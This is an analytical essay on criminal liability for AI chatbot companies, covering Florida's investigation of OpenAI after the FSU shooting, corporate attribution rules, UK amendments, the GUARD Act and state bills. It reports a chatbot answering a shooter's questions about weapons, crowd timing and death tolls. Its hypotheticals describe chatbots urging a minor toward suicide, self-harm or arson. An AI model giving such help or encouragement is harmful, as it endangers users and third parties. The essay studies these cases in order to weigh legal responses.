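On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba and wounded six other people near the student union at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The accused is Phoenix Ikner, then a student there. Investigators say he used the former service gun of his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy (Schneider, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*, 2026). Ikner has pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. The court has moved his trial from October 2026 to 8 June 2027, and the defence still has work to do on his mental state (WTXL, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*, 2026).

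The evidence in that case includes more than 200 messages with an AI. Investigators say Ikner asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would find the most people on campus, according to WYSU's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Caputo (2026) reports in *Uthmeier expands criminal AI investigation to USF murders* that on the morning of the attack he also asked how many deaths it would take to draw national news coverage. Investigators say the chatbot answered his questions.

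Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who had signed both letters, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026. His theory is complicity, since under Florida law anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that someone then commits or attempts can be as guilty as the perpetrator. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General, 2026). He conceded that ChatGPT is not a person but told reporters that this "does not absolve our office" of the duty to investigate (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

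Uthmeier's claim is too hasty even when applied to a person, because Florida's standard jury instruction on complicity requires a conscious intent that the crime take place. A shop assistant who answered a question about ammunition would have no such intent, and neither would a receptionist who told a student when the union was busiest. Somebody who answered all of Ikner's questions, including the one about news coverage, would find it much harder to plead innocence, but a jury would still have to infer what she wanted from what she must have realised.

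OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said that ChatGPT had given "factual responses to questions with information that could be found broadly across public sources". She said the chatbot had not encouraged or promoted anything illegal, and that the company had contacted the police about the suspect's account after the shooting. OpenAI has also asked a federal court to dismiss three civil suits over the attack, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

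That answer is a weak defense to a charge of complicity, because giving someone facts can count as helping them. The Minnesota courts convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting a suicide on that basis. An accomplice also does not generally go free because the killer could have got the same help elsewhere. The answer is a stronger defense to manslaughter, which requires proof that the company caused the deaths. If Ikner could have found everything in a few minutes with a search engine, the deaths would probably have happened anyway.

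Uthmeier seems to have both charges in mind. At his press conference he said his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". He said people would have to answer for it if they knew such events might happen and carried on for profit. That is recklessness, which is not enough for complicity in murder. He also acknowledged that he was unsure whether OpenAI was criminally liable at all.

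He subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on reporting crimes to the police. To identify individuals, he also demanded organisation charts and lists of the staff working on ChatGPT on three dates, including the day of the shooting. The published list of demands does not include internal emails, risk assessments or safety test results, which are the most likely to show who knew what.

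Caputo describes the investigation as the first American attempt to hold AI executives or designers criminally accountable for what their software generates. On 27 April Uthmeier widened it to the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida. The suspect, the roommate of one of them, had asked ChatGPT questions before and after the students disappeared. The later questions fit a charge of complicity poorly, because nobody can encourage a killing after it has happened, and helping to cover one up is a separate, lesser crime.

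The criminal investigation was still open when Uthmeier announced Florida's civil suit (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). It was still open on 8 September, when he said he would also seek new penalties for chatbot companies (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). Three weeks later, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still referred to "possible criminal charges". As of December 2026, no charge against OpenAI or any of its employees has become public.

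### How a company becomes guilty

A company has no hands and no mind, so the law borrows them from its people. Suppose the companion company really does employ the woman. She sends the message about the garage during her shift, meaning every word, partly because users who get enthusiastic replies keep paying. In a US federal court, a prosecutor who wanted to convict the company would take three steps:

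1. Show that an employee or other agent committed the offence, including its mental element.
2. Show that she did it in the course of her job.
3. Show that she meant, at least in part, to benefit the company.

The US Supreme Court accepted this rule for crimes in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), after a railway manager had paid illegal rebates to a shipper. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeal court upheld a hotel company's conviction even though its purchasing agent had threatened a supplier against his manager's express instructions. A policy against encouraging arson would therefore not protect the companion company from conviction. Many states have a narrower rule for serious offences, based on the Model Penal Code, which requires that the board or a senior manager authorised the crime or recklessly tolerated it.

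Under the traditional rule in English law, a company was guilty of most offences requiring a guilty mind only if its "directing mind and will" had committed them. In practice, this meant the board and the few people to whom it had delegated its powers. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that the manager of a single supermarket did not qualify. The woman at the keyboard would not qualify either, so under this rule she could go to prison while her employer was acquitted.

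Parliament loosened the rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Since 26 December 2023, an organisation has been guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how they are run. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends this to all offences, including encouraging suicide. Unlike the American rule, it does not require the manager to have meant to benefit the company. The head of a chatbot division might well count as a senior manager, but the woman still would not.

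If the company replaces her with the chatbot, the prosecutor in either country fails at the first step, because no person has committed an offence that can be attributed to the company.

The gap appears only where nobody wanted the output. A man who builds a chatbot to groom children commits the crime himself, with the program as his instrument, and if he does it for his employer, the ordinary rules apply. But most of the outputs that worry the attorneys general are ones the company did not want. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis argued that because the law defines corporate misconduct through the misconduct of employees, companies will become harder to convict as they hand decisions to algorithms.

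### Reckless staff

The most conventional way to close the gap is to prosecute the company for the decision to release the model, or to leave it running after complaints, rather than for the model's reply. A human being made that decision. If she knew of a serious risk that the model would help people to kill, and took that risk without justification, she was reckless, and the company is liable for her conduct in the usual way.

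Florida has offences that might fit. Manslaughter there includes killing by "culpable negligence", which the courts treat as close to recklessness about human life, and exposing a person to injury through culpable negligence is a misdemeanour. Lawyers told the news agency AFP that recklessness or negligence was the most plausible basis for a charge against OpenAI, according to The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026). Such charges would be much less serious than murder, and the lawyers added that they are often misdemeanours with lighter sentences.

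The hardest part of the definition to prove is "unjustifiably". Every carmaker knows that its cars will kill some people, but nobody calls selling cars reckless for that reason alone. OpenAI points out that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for legitimate purposes and that it keeps working on its safeguards. To overcome that defence, a prosecutor would need more specific evidence, such as proof that someone at the company rejected a cheap fix or overruled a warning.

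OpenAI's knowledge of the danger is easier to argue in the February 2026 shooting in British Columbia, in which eight people died, than in the Florida case. WYSU cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged attacker's account and that alarmed staff had considered going to the police. The company decided against it. Published accounts of the Florida case don't mention staff considering the user before the shooting. But in British Columbia OpenAI failed to report the user, and failing to act is a crime only where there was a duty to act. The company had also banned the user, who opened a second account. A jury could take the ban as proof either that OpenAI understood the danger or that it acted on it.

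Requiring proof of a company's awareness also puts careful companies at a disadvantage. A company that tests its model thoroughly and records the results creates evidence of what it knew, while a careless rival has less on file. The rule that deliberately avoiding knowledge can count as knowledge helps a little, but it applies to people who suspect the truth and choose not to find out, not to a start-up that never thought about the question. Negligence covers that start-up because the test is what a reasonable company would have noticed. This is a good reason for prosecutors to prefer negligence where a statute allows it.

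### Pooled knowledge

Sometimes no single person knows enough to be reckless. One engineer at the companion company knows that its safety filter weakens in long conversations. Someone in marketing knows how many users are under sixteen. A support worker has read the complaints about violent replies. Together they know nearly everything that matters, but each could honestly deny having seen the danger.

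American courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew and treated it as the company's knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by using several cheques at once, and the bank had failed to file the reports required for large cash transactions. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. The appeal court approved this instruction, but it also looked for wilfulness, either in the employees or in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. In a civil fraud case against the contractor Science Applications International in 2010, another federal appeal court refused to let pooled knowledge prove a guilty state of mind. Pooling can therefore establish that a company had the facts, but it is much less certain that it can prove a company was reckless when none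 of its employees was.

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The manslaughter prosecution of its operator in England collapsed because no one senior enough was grossly negligent on their own, and the judge would not add several people's failings together. Parliament eventually responded with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Under that Act, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care, provided that senior management played a substantial part in the breach.

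The offence under the 2007 Act does not require any individual to be guilty, so it avoids the attribution problem better than any other existing British offence. A court could ask how the company tested its chatbot, who had the power to stop a release, and what happened to complaints. However, the Act applies only to deaths, and only where the company owed the victim a duty of care under the law of negligence. A company may well owe that duty to a boy who talks to its chatbot every night, but if the boy kills a lodger the company has never heard of, it is much more doubtful that the company owed the lodger a duty of care.

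Canada has gone further, and since 2004 its Criminal Code has allowed courts to combine the conduct of several representatives of an organisation for offences of negligence, as long as the senior officer responsible for that part of the business departed markedly from the expected standard of care. This rule would fit the case of the companion company, which involves an engineer, a marketer and a support worker, better than anything in American law.

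### Treating the algorithm as part of the company

Diamantis would close the gap at its source by changing what counts as part of the company. He has made two main proposals.

*The Extended Corporate Mind* takes an idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a mind can include things outside the skull. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up when he needs them. They said that if the notebook serves as his memory, it is part of his mind. Diamantis applies the same reasoning to companies, arguing that a company that relies on an automated system to store information or reach decisions should sometimes count as knowing what is on its servers and intending what the system decides. The prosecutor would then not need to find an employee who had read the boy's messages, because the company itself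 would count as knowing what they said.

The proposal works better for knowledge than for intention. A stored record that a fifteen-year-old is talking about burning down a garage is much like an entry in Otto's notebook. It is not obvious that the model's encouraging reply is likewise a decision by the company, and a court that called it one would have to say what the company had decided to bring about.

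In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis turns from the philosophy of mind to labour law. He argues that an algorithm should count as a company's employee, for purposes of liability, if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The company should then be liable for criminal harm the algorithm causes, just as if a human employee had caused it. A chatbot that a company trains, runs on its own servers, can alter at any time and sells by subscription easily meets both conditions. If anyone can download a model's weights, however, the developer gives up most of its control on release, and the business that runs the downloaded copy would be the employer.

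Treating the chatbot as an employee turns the human-comparison test into a rule for attributing its replies to the company, which would give Uthmeier most of what he wants. But for offences that require intent or knowledge, the prosecutor would still have to show that the chatbot had it. That difficulty mostly disappears for offences with an objective test, such as harassment in England.

Neither proposal is existing law. Judges made the American rules of attribution and could in theory extend them, as they did in 1909, but courts are reluctant to widen criminal liability retroactively, because people should be able to know in advance what is a crime. Extending the rules could also be unfair to companies. Under the federal rule, a company can already be guilty despite honest efforts to prevent the offence, so applying that rule to employed algorithms could make a developer guilty because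 of one bad reply among billions. Prosecutors could decline to charge, but developers would have to rely on their discretion.

### What a prosecutor could prove

Two law professors who spoke to AFP think a prosecution under existing law is possible but difficult. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah finds the Florida case tricky because "it was a product that encouraged this crime". He thinks the case would be clearer if internal documents showed that the company had recognised the risks but not taken them seriously enough. Without such documents, he thinks a conviction is possible in theory but would be hard to get. Brandon Garrett of Duke University stresses that the burden of proof is higher in a criminal case than in a civil one.

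Tokson's point explains why prosecutors so often succeed against companies whose products hurt people. A recent example is Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, which received more than $5 billion in criminal fines and penalties in April 2026. Like a chatbot, OxyContin did harm largely through what other people chose to do with it. In its 2020 guilty plea, Purdue admitted that it had misled the federal drug agency about its efforts to stop diversion to the black market, while it went on marketing to prescribers it had good reason to suspect. People had written the reports and drawn up the marketing plans, and prosecutors did not need to charge the company with killing anyone.

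Part of the Purdue case concerned software. The company admitted paying illegal kickbacks to a supplier of electronic health records whose program showed doctors prompts about pain treatment. The prosecutors did not have to ask what the program intended, or whether a particular prompt had caused a particular overdose, because the crime was the deal between the two companies. The Gree case was similar in that it depended on what the company had concealed. If internal papers showed that an AI company had lied to the authorities about what its chatbot tells teenagers, a prosecutor would have a far easier case than the one Uthmeier has described.

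American food and drug law, unlike AI law, also allows executives to be convicted of a violation they had the power to prevent, without proof that they knew of it. Three Purdue executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours on that basis in 2007, but the company went on to commit the later crimes. The 2020 settlement included no charges against individuals, and the Justice Department agreed to collect only $225 million of the penalties in cash, which left more of the bankrupt company's money for the communities that opioids had damaged.

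Tokson expects that even a modest sentence would seriously harm an AI company by damaging its reputation. Garrett doubts that prosecutions can replace rules made in advance, and calls regulation "a much more sensible system".

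## The case for new offences of supplying a dangerous chatbot

English law makes it a crime to sell a knife to anyone under 18. The crime is the sale, so the prosecutor does not have to prove that the shopkeeper wanted anyone to be stabbed or that anyone was stabbed. A shopkeeper who proves that he took all reasonable precautions has a defence. Supporters of a supply offence want a law roughly like this for chatbots. Even if the boy's chatbot cannot commit a crime and nobody at the company wrote its message, a legislature can make it a crime to offer the public a chatbot that sends such messages.

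The conduct element of a supply offence is releasing the chatbot, rather than the reply it gives. The company itself puts the chatbot on the market, so the prosecutor does not have to find a guilty employee whose act counts as the company's. The legislature also chooses the mental element for the new offence, and drafts range from requiring knowledge to requiring no fault.

Supporters of a new supply offence can compare a chatbot's conduct with a person's to argue for the law, but a court would not have to make that comparison. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, makes this kind of argument in *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI*. It describes a chatbot's messages to a boy who took his own life and argues that they "would be subject to criminal penalties if done by a human". Under the bill the group supports, a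 court would ask what the company knew about its product.

### Baroness Kidron's amendments

The most detailed draft of such offences came from Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, as a group of amendments to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. She told the Lords on 18 March 2026 (Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*) that a family whose child is in trouble with a chatbot has nowhere to go for help, because Ofcom does not have to take up a single family's complaint and the police, who do not treat a chatbot as a person, have "no perpetrator to pursue".

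The House of Lords' *Crime and Policing Bill* papers contain the full text. Amendment 360 deals with terrorism, violence and national security, and Amendment 368 with illegal content and harm to children. Each would have created three offences, with a maximum of five years in prison:

- creating, supplying or otherwise making available a chatbot that produces the listed content
- failing to assess the risk that it will
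- failing to deal with that risk

Under Amendment 360, supplying a chatbot without a risk assessment is a crime even if the chatbot never produces anything harmful, whereas under Amendment 368 a missing or inadequate assessment becomes criminal only once the chatbot has produced listed content.

The content covered by Amendment 360 includes language promoting terrorist offences or "real world violence", tactics or target selection for either, and anything that encourages activity threatening public safety. The message telling the boy to burn down the garage easily fits the last category, and a court would not have to decide whether the chatbot or anyone else meant to encourage him.

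Amendment 368 is less successful at avoiding the question of intent. For adult users it covers only illegal content, which the Online Safety Act defines as content that amounts to a listed criminal offence. Whether a message encouraging suicide amounts to an offence depends on the sender's intent, and for bots Ofcom looks at the state of mind of whoever controls them. If a chatbot urges an adult to end his life, the prosecutor may therefore still have to find a person who intended this, which the amendment was supposed to make unnecessary.

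The list for under-18s is wider and mostly avoids the problem, because it describes content by its nature or effect. It covers:

- content that the Online Safety Act classes as harmful to children, which includes encouragement of suicide and self-harm
- a chatbot that mimics a human in a way likely to mislead a child about what it is
- design that coercively or detrimentally prolongs a child's use, whether or not anyone intends that effect
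- content detrimental to equal treatment or to privacy

Much of the conduct the draft covers is not a crime when a person does it. A person cannot deceive a child by claiming to be human, and a friend who keeps a teenager talking until two in the morning has broken no law. Here the draft is regulating products rather than applying the criminal law for people. It still has an odd gap in its coverage of sexual text. The Online Safety Act leaves text-only pornography out of its main category of pornographic content harmful to children. In the version where the chatbot talks to the boy about sex, a prosecutor would therefore probably need the Act's catch-all category, which requires a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children.

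Other amendments dealt with enforcement. A director or manager who consented to or connived at an offence would be guilty along with the company. Ofcom could ask a court to disrupt the service, and would have to consider doing so quickly where lives were at risk. Users would gain a right not to suffer serious harm from the listed content, and a court could enforce that right by injunction.

The defence that matters most to companies requires the accused to prove both that they took reasonable steps to avoid the offence, including a written risk assessment, and that they gave users a clear way to report bad content. Red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, is a separate defence.

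The wording needed more work. One paragraph on companion chatbots requires the risk assessment to ensure that the chatbot "has language and framing" suggesting that the relationship should exclude others, which is surely the opposite of what Kidron meant. The mistake would be easy to correct, and she offered to improve the text with the government, but it would have been a bad mistake to leave in a law carrying five years in prison.

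### The votes and the enacted law

The Lords approved the amendments on 18 March against the wishes of the government, which preferred to extend the Online Safety Act by regulations. The House of Commons rejected the amendments on 14 April and proposed instead that ministers report by 31 December 2026 on progress towards those regulations, unless they had put draft regulations before Parliament by then.

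On 16 April Kidron asked the Lords to insist on her version. In Parallel Parliament's transcript of the final debate, she complained that she had met "process, not action" at every stage. Lord Hanson, the minister, replied that both sides wanted to protect children and disagreed only about the most effective and enforceable way to do it. She lost by 121 votes to 115, and the vote closely followed party lines. According to the division record in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), 117 of the 121 were Labour peers, while her supporters included 46 Conservatives, 37 Liberal Democrats and one Labour peer.

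Some lawyers have nevertheless told their clients that the offence survived. *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a note by the law firm Clyde & Co, lists a new crime of developing or making available chatbots that generate prohibited content. Wiggin, another firm, describes the same crime in words very close to those of Kidron's amendment, which suggests that somebody was working from the bill as it left the Lords in March. The votes show that the offence did not survive, since an amendment becomes law only if both Houses agree to it. A third firm, Stephenson Harwood, is closer to the parliamentary record in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, where it expects ministers to deal with chatbots through secondary legislation.

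The Act does create supply offences for some AI tools. One covers making, possessing or supplying a program that was made or adapted to generate child abuse images. Another covers making available "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The House of Commons Library (2026) lists this second offence among the government's amendments.

Both offences concern tools made for a bad purpose. Someone who adapts an image model to produce child abuse material shows his intent by adapting it, so the law can infer guilt from the product. A companion chatbot has no such purpose, and it produces millions of harmless conversations and occasionally a terrible one. Parliament accepted supply offences for tools made for a bad purpose but declined, by six votes in the Lords, to extend them to products such as companion chatbots.

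### The GUARD Act

The leading American draft, Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, would create two federal crimes, both of which require fault. Under the revised text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), a person would commit either crime by making a chatbot publicly available "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it does certain things to people under 18. The first crime covers chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct, describe or simulate such conduct to them erotically, or give them erotic material of specified kinds. The second covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, injure themselves, or carry out homicide or "imminent unlawful physical or sexual violence".

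The bill would cover the three conversations in which the chatbot urges the boy to end his life, urges him to hurt himself, or simulates sex with him. It might not cover the fourth, in which the chatbot encourages him to burn the garage, because burning an empty building may not count as physical violence. The company would argue that its chatbot had encouraged a property crime. The bill would clearly apply if the message had told the boy to attack the neighbour that night.

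Hawley's first version was broader, covering anyone who would "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot, according to the text reproduced by Bill Sponsor. Its sexual offence applied if the chatbot merely "poses a risk" of soliciting minors, according to the text on the U.S. Congress website. The revised bill drops design and development and applies only if the chatbot actually does what the bill forbids, but it raises the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per offence.

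The bill does not explain how to count offences. If the crime is making the chatbot available, a company that releases one chatbot has arguably committed one offence, however many children the chatbot harms. A $250,000 fine is very little to a large AI developer. If each child or each conversation is a separate offence, the fines could ruin a small developer. Neither crime carries a prison sentence, and federal law ordinarily classes such crimes as infractions, its lowest grade. The stigma of a conviction might therefore matter more than the fine.

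Other parts of the bill would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. Under the revised text, the boy should not have had access to a companion chatbot.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026, as bereaved parents watched. Senator Hawley's office announced the result the same day in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Katie Britt, one of the bill's lead sponsors, argued that companies whose machines can solve some of the hardest problems can surely stop them from enticing children into suicide. In her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), she urged party leaders to bring the bill quickly to the full Senate.

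As of December 2026, no vote there has been reported and the bill is not law. Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* describes a stark difference over criminal liability between the bill and the rival CHATBOT Act. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, another Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals in August, some of them on chatbots, that conflict with a package the House had already passed and several senators called "toothless".

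### Florida's proposal

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced his own plan on 8 September 2026. He said that "a chatbot cannot be charged" but that the corporation that designed and trained it can. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that liability could extend to any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that takes part in a crime, including a business with practical control over the system's training or safety settings. Penalties would include fines, payments to victims and a court-ordered monitor inside the company. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* adds that a court could suspend the company's activity in Florida.

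Uthmeier's office did not publish the proposal's full text or specify what a company must have known or intended, so it is unclear whether the proposal would change much. Existing law on complicity already covers a company whose staff intend to help a killer. If the new law also required intent, it would mainly add penalties. Without that requirement, a company could be guilty because a stranger misused its product.

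Uthmeier's remarks suggest he wants liability to require some kind of fault. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) quotes him asking about executives, "What intentionality was there? How aware were they". The trade site Forkast says the proposal would make companies liable if they fail to address known loopholes, which would put it close to the GUARD Act's standard of reckless disregard.

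Legislators cannot consider a bill until March 2027 unless the governor or legislative leaders call a special session. A new offence also could not help Uthmeier convict OpenAI over the 2025 shooting, because the US Constitution bars states from punishing conduct that was not a crime at the time.

### Tennessee and Texas

Reports that Tennessee made it a felony to train AI to encourage suicide describe a bill that differs from the one that passed. As introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1455* (2026) and its Senate twin would have punished anyone who "knowingly" trained an AI system to encourage suicide or homicide. They also covered training AI to provide emotional support, act as a companion or simulate a human being, as LegiList's *SB 1493* (2026) sets out. The offence would have been a Class A felony, the same grade as second-degree murder, which carries 15 to 60 years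 in prison in Tennessee. Victims could also have sued for $150,000 without proving their losses.

The bill would probably have missed its main target, because companies do not knowingly train chatbots to encourage suicide. The encouragement is a by-product of training them to be agreeable. But companies do knowingly train chatbots to offer emotional support, so designers of a product that comforts lonely people would have risked the same sentence as murderers.

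On 23 April 2026 legislators replaced the bill's entire text with an order for a study. The amended bill became law on 22 May, and the report is due by 31 January 2027 (FastDemocracy, 2026). TACIR, the state commission doing the study, notes in its *Research Plan* (2026) that even developers do not always know how a chatbot will respond. That is a good reason to distrust an offence that depends on what someone knowingly trained a chatbot to do.

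A second Tennessee bill came closer to creating a supply offence. It made "coercive suicide" a Class D felony, punishable by 2 to 12 years, and at first it applied to the owners of AI systems as well as to human beings. An owner would have been guilty if the user told the system that they intended to commit suicide, the system encouraged it, and the owner knew or should have known that this could happen and negligently let the user have access. The Senate removed the part about AI on 9 March, as LegiList's *SB 1815* (2026) records.

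The rest of the bill passed unanimously, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Rep. Ryan Williams passes bill to criminalize coercive suicide* (2026), and the State of Tennessee lists it as in force from 1 July 2026. A woman who intentionally encourages the boy to end his life that night now commits a felony. A company whose chatbot sends the same message can't be charged under the clause written for such companies, because legislators deleted it.

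Texas has gone further, though its penalties are civil rather than criminal. Since 1 January 2026 its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has banned developing or deploying an AI system with the intention of inciting people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The ban requires proof of that intention, so it is hard to use against a company that did not mean its system to do this.

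### The drafts side by side

The table gives the two Tennessee drafts in their original form, because the versions that passed contain no offence for AI companies.

| Draft | Fault required | Content | Defendant | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidron, Amendment 360 | None stated for supply; defence of reasonable steps | Promotion of terrorism or violence; threats to national security or public safety | Anyone who creates or supplies the chatbot | 5 years in prison, a fine, or both |
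| Kidron, Amendment 368 | As above | Illegal content; for under-18s, also harmful, misleading or exploitative content | As above | As above |
| GUARD Act, revised | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Sexual content for minors; inducing them to suicide, self-harm or violence | Anyone who makes the chatbot publicly available | $250,000 per offence |
| Florida | Not specified | Any crime in which the AI system takes part | Owner, controller or distributor | Fines, payments to victims, monitor, suspension |
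| Tennessee SB 1493, original | Knowledge | Encouraging suicide or homicide; companionship; imitating a human | Anyone who trains the AI | 15 to 60 years in prison |
| Tennessee SB 1815, original AI clause | Negligence | Encouraging imminent suicide after the user discloses intent | Owner of the AI system | 2 to 12 years in prison |

The choice of defendant matters where one company trains a model and another turns it into a companion chatbot. Florida's proposal and Kidron's amendments could apply to both companies. The GUARD Act seems to target the company that offers the finished chatbot to the public, while the original Tennessee felony seems to target whoever trained the model. If the harm came from the persona that the second company wrote, punishing only the first would be a mistake.

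### A chatbot that goes wrong once in a million conversations

Suppose the companion company hosts ten million conversations a month, and on average one in a million contains a reply urging a user under 18 to end their life. The chatbot would then send about ten such replies a month, though nobody at the company wants it to.

The company may honestly have missed the fault before release, even if it appears within days afterwards. If each test conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance that all *n* of them go well is (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ. For 100,000 tests, a serious effort for a small company, that is about 90 per cent. The company would need about three million tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

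Under Kidron's Amendment 368, the supply offence is complete as soon as the first of those replies appears, since the chatbot is now one that "produces" listed content. The low failure rate does not by itself excuse the company, which must prove the defence. It has a good chance of doing so if it documented its 100,000 tests, acted on the results and gave users a report button. A company with the same failure rate but no such records would be guilty. Safety tests would therefore help a company defend itself, which reverses an awkward feature of prosecutions for recklessness, where they can become evidence against it.

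The company would probably not be liable under the GUARD Act on the day of release, because it neither knew of the fault nor disregarded it. Its position changes by the second month, when it knows from complaints that the chatbot sends such messages and still makes it available. Its lawyers would argue that a product which behaves well 999,999 times in a million does not "solicit" minors to commit suicide in any ordinary sense, and that nobody disregards a risk they are working to reduce. A prosecutor would rely on the wording of the ten messages. The maximum fine for that month is $250,000 if the release is the offence, or $2.5 million if each reply is a separate offence.

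In Florida the answer depends on a text that has not been written yet. Suicide is not a crime there, but deliberately assisting one is manslaughter, so the prosecution would have to argue that a chatbot "participates in a crime" when a person in its place would have committed one. Even then, liability might arise only if someone died. Two companies with identical chatbots would then be treated differently if only one of them had a user who acted on what he read.

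The original Tennessee felony gives the strangest result. The company is guilty because of all the conversations in which the chatbot was a companion as intended, but not because of the ten terrible replies, which it never knowingly trained the chatbot to write. The deleted clause on coercive suicide is more sensible here. Liability would depend on whether the user had disclosed his intent and whether leaving the service open to him was negligent, and a company that ignored its first ten reports would struggle to deny negligence.

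### Vagueness

Critics think these drafts do not define the crime clearly enough. The Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think tank, complains in *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* that the bill punishes design choices that create the possibility of harm instead of the harm itself. That fairly described the original wording, under which a chatbot had only to pose a risk. The criminal law does sometimes punish mere risk, as when it convicts a dangerous driver who hits nobody. But drivers can see the road and have a fairly settled idea of what dangerous driving is, while AI developers have nothing comparable. The revised bill meets much of this objection by requiring that the chatbot actually solicit or induce, words that courts have long interpreted.

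The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, still objects to the revised version. It argues that fines of $250,000 "under vague standards" will lead companies, especially small ones, to block young users or switch off conversational features. The bill bans minors from using companion chatbots anyway, so this worry is more serious for homework helpers and general assistants. A cautious company might stop these from discussing suicide with a sixteen-year-old who is writing an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* or is frightened about a friend.

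Kidron's drafts are much easier to criticise as vague. Amendment 360 does not define "threatens national security", and Amendment 368 does not define "detrimental to equality of treatment", so a developer could not test for either with any confidence. Her best reply is that the lists can be shortened. Before the March vote, she asked the government to come back with something "narrow and to the point" if it could not accept her text. An offence limited to encouraging children to kill or injure themselves would avoid nearly all of the vagueness, and most of the case she made to the Lords would still support it.

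### Guilt without fault

A person who creates a chatbot that produces listed content commits Kidron's supply offence even if they did not intend the content, did not know of it and were not careless. English judges dislike such offences when the penalty is serious. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), a teacher had let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who, without her knowledge, smoked cannabis there. Magistrates convicted her of being concerned in managing premises used for that purpose. The House of Lords quashed the conviction, holding that courts should presume that Parliament requires a guilty mind unless it shows otherwise. A court might apply the same presumption to the supply of a chatbot and require knowledge, which would make Kidron's offence similar to the GUARD Act's. But the defence of reasonable steps would have little purpose if the prosecutor had to prove knowledge, so the court would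 more likely conclude that Parliament did not mean to require it.

Supporters can point to the Bribery Act 2010, under which a British company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The company can be guilty even if its directors knew nothing, because it profits from the activity and is the only one able to supervise it. A chatbot company likewise profits from its chatbot and is the only one able to supervise it.

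Unlike the bribery offence, which applies only to organisations and is punished by a fine, Kidron's applies to anyone who "creates" a chatbot and carries up to five years in prison. A student who builds one and puts it online for free, with no risk assessment and no report button, would have no defence if it gave one of her friends a dangerous answer. The burden of proof makes this worse, because she must prove that her steps were reasonable.

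Limiting the offence to companies and fines would remove most of the unfairness, and supporters would lose little, since directors who connived could still face a separate charge. But it would not settle what "reasonable steps" means for a fault that 100,000 tests will usually miss. Jurors can judge whether a shopkeeper should have asked a boy his age before selling him a knife, but to judge the companion company they would have to decide whether ten such replies in ten million conversations is a good record or a disgraceful one. Kidron's amendments set no failure rate for them to apply.

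## The case for duties of care and regulation instead of prosecution

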